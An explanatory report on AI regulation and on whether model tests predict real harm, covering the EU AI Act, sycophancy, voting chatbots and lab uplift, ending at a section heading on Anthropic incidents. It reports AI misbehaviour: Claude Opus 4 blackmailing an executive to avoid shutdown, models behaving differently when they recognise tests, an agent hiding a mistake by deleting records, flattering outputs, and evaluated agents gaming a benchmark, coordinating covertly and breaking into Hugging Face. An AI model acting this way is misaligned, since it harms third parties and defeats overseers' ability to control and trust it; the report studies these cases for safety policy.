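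A system's risk level depends mainly on its intended purpose, which a company can't define through its terms of use alone. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the purpose includes whatever the provider describes in its sales materials and technical documents. A developer whose terms forbid hiring decisions, but whose advertisements show recruiters using the system to rank candidates, would have trouble denying that hiring was an intended purpose.

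A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only puts CVs into a standard format. The provider has to write down its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so a tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk. The exemption solves part of the problem with Texas's HB 1709, which might have covered every small step towards a hiring decision, but the EU list still expressly includes systems for placing targeted job advertisements. Most of the burden there falls on the company that built the system rather than on the employers that use it.

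The rules on models apply whatever the model is used for. Anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

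The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The figure for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, 1.2 × 10²⁶, is twelve times the Act's threshold. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as how many businesses use it.

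The Act describes the extra duties in only a few lines, and a code of practice for general-purpose models gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. Their assessment of a model must also consider some of the deployment context, including what tools the model can use, how closely people oversee it and how many people it reaches.

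Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused when it came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A signatory can use the code to show how it meets its duties, but the Commission may not agree. In the preamble to their July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Parliament and Council noted that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied.

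### The four uses under the Act

The marketing tool, the CV tool, the companion chatbot and the internal coding agent all run on the same model, but the Act treats them differently. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Use | Level of risk | Duties that come with the use |
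|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy | Transparency only | The provider marks the text as AI-generated, in a form that software can read |
| CV screening | High | The provider manages risks, tests and documents the tool, and designs it so that people can oversee it. The recruiter follows the instructions, oversees the tool and tells applicants about it |
| Companion chatbot | Transparency only | The provider makes sure users know they are talking to AI, and marks the output |
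| Internal coding agent | No special duties | None |

The model's developer also has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are the same whether a customer uses the model to write slogans or to reject job applicants. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer has to test whether it could help with biological weapons. The Act leaves checking how the recruiter's applicants fare to the CV tool's provider.

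If the advertising agency types its style guide into the developer's ready-made assistant, the agency is a deployer and the developer is the provider, which has to mark the text. If the agency builds its own tool around the model, it becomes a provider even if nobody outside the agency uses the tool, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

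For the applicant whom the CV tool ranked 21st out of 300, the most valuable part of the Act may be that the recruiter has to tell her software was involved. She might never learn this under liability law, and knowing it at least lets her ask about the software.

The law places few requirements on companion chatbots, although they have led to many American lawsuits. Apart from the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, the provider mainly has to make clear that the chatbot is AI. The law treats systems that recognise emotions as high-risk, but in Osborne Clarke's copy the definition covers only systems that work from biometric data. A chatbot that infers from a user's voice that they are desperate may therefore meet the definition, but one that infers it from typed messages does not, even though the messages could well reveal more.

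This leaves a gap in incident reporting. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems and developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which include the death of one person. The chatbot's provider is neither, so if a user died after months of conversation, it would have no duty under the Act to report the death. The model's developer would have to report it only if the developer learned of it. Developers that follow the code of practice are expected to make it easy for downstream companies to pass on such information, but the code can't oblige a chatbot company to do so.

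The internal agent doesn't trigger any special duties because writing code isn't on the high-risk list. If the developer also sells the underlying model in the EU, the general-purpose duties apply to that model. If the developer only uses the model internally, much less of the Act applies, partly because it exempts research and testing before release.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building anything. *Article 25*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, lists ways this can happen with a high-risk system. A recruiter becomes the provider of someone else's CV tool if it substantially modifies the tool or sells it under its own brand, though in the case of rebranding the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. A company also becomes a provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk.

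That last rule matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose the recruiter, instead of buying a CV tool, pastes 300 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best twenty. She has probably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose, and if so she is the provider of a high-risk system. She would have to assess the risks of a product she can use only through a chat window, and produce technical documentation for it.

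The 2026 amendment specifies that the chatbot's original provider must give her the technical documents she needs, tell her about "known limitations and failure modes", and let her test the system. But the European Parliament and Council kept an exception for providers that have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one.

The exception lets any supplier of a general-purpose chatbot avoid the paperwork by adding one sentence to its terms that forbids the use. There is a fair argument for the exception, since a company shouldn't have to do paperwork for a use it has forbidden. But it leaves responsibility for 300 applicants with the person who knows least about how the system works, and although a regulator can still punish her, that won't make the ranking fairer.

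A company that builds a dedicated CV tool is in a better position, because it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier setting out the information and technical access it will get. Breaking this rule can now bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule therefore seems impractical for a developer that lets anyone download its model, since on its face it requires a written agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk system, including companies the developer has never heard of.

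Fine-tuning can turn a customer into the provider of a model as well as of a system. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the customer's extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the trillion-parameter model, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the companion chatbot's maker trained the model further on 100 million tokens of affectionate conversation, it would use far less:

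6 × 10¹² parameters × 10⁸ tokens = 6 × 10²⁰ calculations

That is about 1/67,000 of the amount needed. The chatbot's maker therefore takes on no duties for the model, even if the extra training has made it flatter users much more. The original developer remains responsible for the model it supplied, but has no reason to test a version it has never seen.

Real supply chains have more links than this. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes between companies that train the original model, those that fine-tune it, those that build it into a product and those that use the product. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from the regulation think tank CERRE, also finds that real chains are far more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act. A contract between two companies won't be enough to explain a biased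 ranking if four companies each hold part of the explanation.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and member state governments agreed to a delay, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now shows the main stages finishing in August 2028.

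| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudifier" tools; marking of output from systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk applications, such as CV screening |
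| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules on models were not delayed. According to the text of the law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, they began to apply in August 2025, except for the article on fines, which followed a year later. For the 16 months after that, the Commission can fine a developer for failing to assess whether its model helps with biological weapons, but nobody can use the Act's high-risk rules against the maker of a biased CV tool. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to the tool. The high-risk rules were delayed because standards were missing, not because of a decision that catastrophes matter more.

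A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the European Parliament and Council, this covers every unit of the same type and model, even those sold later. A company could launch a CV tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For other systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. If a supplier replaces the language model inside the tool but keeps the same screens, the design may look unchanged to a customer, even though the old test results would mean very little.

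The amendment also added the ninth ban. Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal to supply an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. A system is illegal if its purpose is to make such material. A system not designed for this, such as a general image generator, is also illegal if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result, no significant technical modification is needed to produce it, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by making such material on purpose.

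This is the closest the Act comes to merging the two approaches in one rule. The harm is specific to an application, but whether a general-purpose system is legal depends on what it can do and how well its provider restrains it. The preamble lists safeguards at several levels, from cleaning the training data to filtering output and detecting abusive accounts. It also addresses a model's inability to tell whether the person in a picture consented, the problem that led Narayanan and Kapoor to withdraw one of their exceptions. A system designed to make intimate images must come with a way to collect and prove consent, which the company that distributes the system can ask for.

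Another change puts the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems whose provider also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The AI Office can therefore examine a developer's own companion chatbot together with the model. If an unrelated firm builds the same chatbot on the same model, a national authority supervises the chatbot while the Commission supervises the model. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model may ask the AI Office for help, but that procedure covers only high-risk systems, which excludes the unrelated firm's chatbot.

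### Starting from the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, which would avoid many of these problems of definition. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research on broadly capable models counts, so a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software should not be covered.

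They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug once because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they monitor banks continuously because a problem inside a bank can make its products risky overnight. AI companies are more like banks because they keep changing their models and have to defend them against new attacks.

Under this approach, a law doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, which is hard to do when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that instead of reporting on each new model, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report big decisions as they arise. The internal coding agent would be covered, because the reporting requirement would apply whether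 or not the developer sells the model.

A company might try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Banking law already has tests for treating companies under common control as one, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be easy to spot. California's SB 53 is a partial step toward a spending test, since its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute. But those duties would not cover a laboratory that spent $3 billion a year and sold nothing, whereas a spending test would.

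The proposal leaves open what the companies would have to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention disclosure as a minimum. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble nuclear regulation. They admit they might disagree with each other about which to choose.

GAAIA, a bill in the US Congress, would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under SB 315, a recent Illinois law, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. GAAIA's auditors would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate for catastrophic risks. This would address a weakness of SB 53, which rewards companies for making promises too vague to break.

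In all these schemes, the developer gives information to the government, an auditor or the public. A recruiter would learn only what the developer chose to publish about her CV tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave out narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, so the controller in the chemical plant would need a separate law. They acknowledge that their approach also does little about a developer that spends $200 million on a model anyone can download.

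### Joining upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, take an engineering approach and suggest that downstream work on products and upstream work on frontier models each have something the other lacks.

Downstream engineers have long dealt with common mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. The idea could help upstream researchers judge the filters around a model. Suppose one filter checks what users ask and another checks what the model answers, and each misses one harmful exchange in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if the developer built both filters from the same language model, they may miss many of the same exchanges. If the second filter misses half of what the first one misses, one in 200 gets through,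 50 times as many, and testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference.

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a language model fine-tuned to plan voyages for ships without crews. The ship's engineers know about tides, traffic and what happens if the engine fails, but they may not know that language models can invent plausible details or answer a reworded question differently. The developer would have to tell them how the model tends to fail, and the engineers would have to report back what went wrong at sea. The amended AI Act promises some new providers the kind of documents and test access these engineers would need.

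The weak point is the fine-tuning, because it changes the model. The developer's test results may no longer hold, and the ship's engineers may lack the skill or access to repeat the tests. Each group could reasonably believe that the other had checked. McDermid and colleagues offer their ideas as directions for research, and nobody has yet shown that a combined assessment catches failures that separate ones miss.

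### Permissions and loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that people assessing loss of control, the risk that an AI system might act against its makers' wishes, should pay as much attention to things outside the model as to the model itself. They propose limiting the settings in which people deploy AI, the tools and resources it can reach, and the permissions it has. One advantage is that companies can do this now, while researchers are still working out how to make a model's goals trustworthy.

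Suppose the coding agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 100,000, and two companies each give it a million tasks a year, so each can expect ten attempts. At the first company, an engineer reviews every change and catches nine of the attempts, and the tenth reaches only test software. The second company lets the agent approve its own changes and gives it the password to the customer database, so all ten attempts reach live systems. A test of the model would produce the same score for both companies because they use the same agent.

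Neither the developer nor the deployer could work this out alone. A single customer can't measure a rate as low as one in 100,000 in a short trial, so the developer has to measure it by studying the agent across many customers. Only the deployer knows who reviews the changes and which passwords the agent has. If the developer assumes that customers supervise the agent, and customers assume that the developer made it safe, nobody will have assessed the agent together with the way it is used.

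Assessors still need to test a model whose permissions are limited, because permissions restrain only an agent that can't get around them. An agent that is good at hacking may find a password that nobody gave it. The more capable the model, the less an assessor can infer from a list of its permissions.

### Starting from the industry

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (American Enterprise Institute, 4 December 2026), Howell argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't have to do both alone. The example of the two companies supports this, since most of the difference in danger came from choices the developer didn't make. Hospitals and banks also have regulators who already know how patients get hurt or how savers lose money.

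Those regulators would need to know which model a hospital's software uses, when the supplier changes it and what faults other customers have found. The developer has most of this information. Regulators would also have to share it across industries. If a bank discovered that its agent had deleted records to hide a mistake, a hospital with the same agent would want to know, but a banking regulator has no particular reason to tell the hospital. Regulators who followed Wang and colleagues' "risk chain" from an intention to an injury would need to share information between agencies in the same way.

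Howell's approach would suit three of the four uses fairly well, because advertising, hiring and consumer products all have authorities that could take charge of them. The coding agent that the developer uses internally is harder to place, because it is used in AI development, an industry with no long-established regulator like those for banks and medicines.

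## Does testing a model by itself predict harm in use?

A hospital regulator who relies on a developer's test results assumes that they help predict what will happen to patients. Researchers can check this by testing a model alone, watching people use it, and comparing the results.

Supporters of assessing applications expect tests of a model by itself to predict harm in use poorly. Wang and colleagues, who warned of the "framing trap", call the relationship between general capabilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", because the questions in standard tests (benchmarks) seldom resemble the work people give models. On this view, a model with excellent scores can fail in use, and two models with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm.

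Supporters of general assessment expect a fault in a model to appear in many products at once, and to disappear from all of them when the developer fixes it. They also expect that a model that can't do something in tests won't be able to do it in use. Both sides could be partly right, since a test might give a badly wrong estimate of how much harm a model causes and still correctly rank two models by harm.

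### Medical advice

The clearest comparison comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led by the University of Oxford. It gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

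| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | About the same as people using a model |

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 per cent of its conversations with users, so roughly half the drop happened before the model had given a useful answer and half afterwards. Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. When the model suggested the right condition, it usually suggested wrong ones too, and users had trouble choosing between them. When two users described much the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

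Bean and colleagues also tried a cheaper substitute for human volunteers by having a second language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the volunteers, and their results did little to predict where real people would fail.

The headline comparison, 94.9 against 34.5 per cent, slightly overstates the case against testing models by themselves. Patients come to harm mainly by taking the wrong course of action, and the models on their own chose the right one only 56.3 per cent of the time. A developer who had tested for this, and not just for medical knowledge, would have had reason to worry before any patient used the product.

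The study also tested only three models, too few to show whether better models lead to better decisions. Even a correlation of 0.99 between the models' scores and their users' results could easily be chance. Newer models may recover some of what patients leave out by asking more follow-up questions, but measuring how much that helps would take another trial.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own staff's work. It measured usefulness rather than harm, but the inference from a benchmark to real tasks is the same. In October 2026, the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

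Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of those standards on average. The researchers count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

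On that occasion the benchmarks had ranked the leaders fairly well. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and they tied on the real work. A month later the index no longer matched results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index.

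Part of the explanation may be that a single score can hide differences between subjects. In Lee's breakdown of the October models, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics, at 170, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A sample of about a dozen tasks is also small. With 11 tasks, a 50-point difference on one would move the average by about 4.5 points.

More realistic tests don't necessarily agree with each other, either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. A law firm that chose its model by Epoch's results could therefore choose wrongly. This supports Wang and colleagues more strongly than a simple failure of benchmarks would, because even a good test of one kind of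 work may reveal little about how well a model does another.

Benchmarks have been better at predicting the direction of change than its size. The Remote Labor Index has AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Fable 5 later completed 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Rising benchmark scores gave reason to expect an improvement, but not to predict its size. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even tasks like these are more self-contained than most jobs.

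### Voting questions and missing safeguards

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports that a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voting logistics in October 2026 and found 14 per cent of the answers wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

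Anthropic objected that part of the test was run through its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on its models, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results through the ordinary web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Testing through a developer interface is close to testing the model alone. If Anthropic is right, the test overstated the harm from the consumer product, and the safeguards around the model prevent many errors. If the nonprofit is right, the test predicted the product's errors well even without those safeguards. The two could settle the disagreement by putting the same questions through both interfaces on the same day. They would need about 500 answers from each to reliably tell an error rate of 33 per cent from one of 25 per cent.

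Testers have known about this problem for years. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects (2024) had more than 40 election officials and AI experts judge the answers five models gave to 26 questions through developer interfaces. None of the models gave the correct answer that Texas bars voters from wearing a campaign hat at the polls. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but noted that other AI services are built on them. A voter who uses one of those services may get the model without the web chatbot's safeguards, so the developer-interface result could be the better guide to the answers that voter sees.

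De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran a larger test with the same limitation, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In June 2026 they collected 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten American states, half in English and half in Spanish. They reached five of the models through developer interfaces with web search switched on, and typed the questions into Meta's consumer chatbot by hand. They warn that Meta's results are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

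The error rate depends heavily on what testers count as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study that found a much higher rate than the two later tests.

| Test | Models | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | 5 | Inaccurate | Half |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | 4 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
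| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 (English) | 6 | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 7 | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

De la Fuente and colleagues also counted answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, which raised their figure from 12 to 29 per cent. The June and October tests used different questions, models and states, so comparing their figures in the final column does not show that chatbots became less accurate.

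The Spanish results are better evidence that context matters, because the researchers changed little except the user's language. Across all models, the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 per cent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell more than 20 points from 84 per cent, so the gap between them grew from about five points to roughly 20. A county that picked a chatbot on its English scores could have served its Spanish-speaking voters badly.

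A product can also contain correct information that the model lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership to show people reliable information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when they ask ChatGPT how or where to vote. A tester who used only the developer interface might never see that information. The States United Democracy Center (2026) studied nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that the two sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A wrong answer does less damage if the voter also visits the official site, but none of these tests measured whether any voters missed a deadline.

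OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that customers normally have. OpenAI says this made the comparison with rival models fair, and that Astra did even better with these protections on. Customers need both results, since some will switch the protections off.

### Novices in the laboratory

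*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help untrained people do physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together represented a complex virology procedure. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

Of those with a model, 5.2 per cent (about four of 77) completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five of 76) of those without. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

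The result is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not rule out a rise of about six percentage points in the share who finish, which would nearly double that share. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. In an early 2024 trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, OpenAI had found that access to GPT-4 improved the accuracy of written answers mildly at most.

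The two 2026 papers suggest that a model's score on written questions predicts how much it helps with written work much better than how much it helps with lab work. In the lab, a novice still has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it to the model. An assessor estimating catastrophic risk, as in the earlier worked example, should therefore be slow to assume that a large improvement in planning extends to the later stages.

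### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about their mental health.

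OpenAI traced the problem partly to training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, the company had tested the update in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model, including maths, coding and safety | Looked good, but none measured sycophancy for launch decisions |
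| Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| A trial with a small share of real users | People seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision. It was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release.

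Supporters of general assessment can point out that the fault was in the model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI fixed the problem for all of them by restoring an earlier version, which no recruiter or app maker could have done. A suitable model test was also feasible, since researchers at Anthropic had published tests of sycophancy in 2023. An evaluator could have given the model a few hundred bad plans and counted how often it praised them.

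Supporters of assessing applications can reply that the model passed the tests its developer ran, and that users discovered the harm within days. The damage also depended on what people were using ChatGPT for. Flattery does little harm when the subject is a poem, but it can be dangerous when someone has just stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. To fix the problem, it first changed the model's instructions and then replaced the model.

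The trial with real users is a problem for both accounts. It took place in the actual product, but it still produced the wrong result because it measured whether people liked the model. A sycophantic model will do well on that measure almost by definition. To detect the problem, somebody had to decide that flattery was a harm and count it, which they could have done in the laboratory or in the product.

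### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of ordinary chat.

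A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes what the model does. In an Anthropic experiment from June 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at an invented company and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model used blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

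If a model with those two rates recognised 80 per cent of its tests, the tester would record blackmail in about 16 per cent of them (0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1), less than a third of the rate when the model took the situation to be real. The model's belief may not explain the whole gap between the two rates, because Anthropic didn't control what the model believed, and the runs that seemed real to it may have differed in other ways. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, Anthropic's researchers intervened more directly by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

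Tests of applications, like tests of models, are less reliable when the model can tell it is being tested. An auditor who checks the CV tool with 200 invented applicants, identical except for their surnames, gives the model a strong hint that this is a test. So does an investigator who poses as a lonely teenager on a companion app in a few tidy messages. A model that treats those cases with special care could pass both audits and then behave differently with real people. A model may also mistake real work for an exercise and take risks because it assumes its actions have no real consequences.

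Application assessors have an advantage because they can use real cases. An employer can rerun last year's CVs with the identifying details removed, and a chatbot company can have a new model continue real past conversations. Neither looks much like a test. This method works for common harms, but it can't show how a model would behave if it had an opportunity to seize control of a company's computers, because past records contain few or no such opportunities.

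### Which harms the tests predict

Tests of the model alone are most reliable for faults that don't depend much on the user. If a model outputs someone's private data or malfunctions when given a planted phrase, it will probably do the same in any product that lets the phrase through. Tests can also set a rough ceiling on what novices can do with a model's help. In the medical study and the computer-based biology study, the models generally did better alone than novices did with their help. But an expert might get more out of a model than it achieves alone, so a developer who wants to rule out a danger has to test with skilled people too.

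Tests of a model by itself are much less reliable where a person has to describe a problem, judge the answer and act on it, as patients do. Unfair treatment is also hard to predict from such tests. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of speech recognition that makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test of the model can measure those mistakes, but the harm they do depends on whether a court puts the transcript into its official record and whether anyone corrects it first. Raman and colleagues think researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness when the model is used, and want developers to fund research on this.

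The gap between test results and harm in use may be smaller for agents. When a model plans and carries out a whole task itself, the result doesn't depend on a user understanding its advice, so a test of the agent resembles its use more closely than a medical exam resembles a consultation. The surroundings can still differ, including the defences an agent would meet, and UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview left open how it would perform against such defences.

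The largest gap in the evidence is whether models that score worse on tests also do more harm in use. Researchers could put ten models into the same product, assign users to them at random, and compare each model's earlier test scores with the harm its users suffered. With ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance. Companies already run similar trials when they release updates gradually, but they would have to record harms such as bad medical decisions instead of users' approval.

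For novices in the laboratory, someone would need to repeat the 2025 trial with current models and more people. The new trial would need about 320 participants in each group, four times as many as before, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent. Repeating it with the same tasks for each new generation of models would show whether novices' success in the laboratory rises with benchmark scores.

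## Harm that occurs before there is a product

Testing a model can itself do harm. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also got into third parties' computers during tests. Product law usually applies once a company sells something or puts it into service, but these agents were only being tested.

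### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. OpenAI had invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one person from the safety group Redwood Research to study the agents' records.

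The trouble started with exercises that flaws in the benchmark had made impossible. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found one that would have worked on all of them. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. The most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

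*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. The agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

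METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the team had AI agents do much of the reading, and it admits those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. More seriously, the agreement excluded the question of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR therefore describes in detail how the agents it studied behaved, but can't say whether better precautions would have stopped them.

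### Anthropic's four incidents

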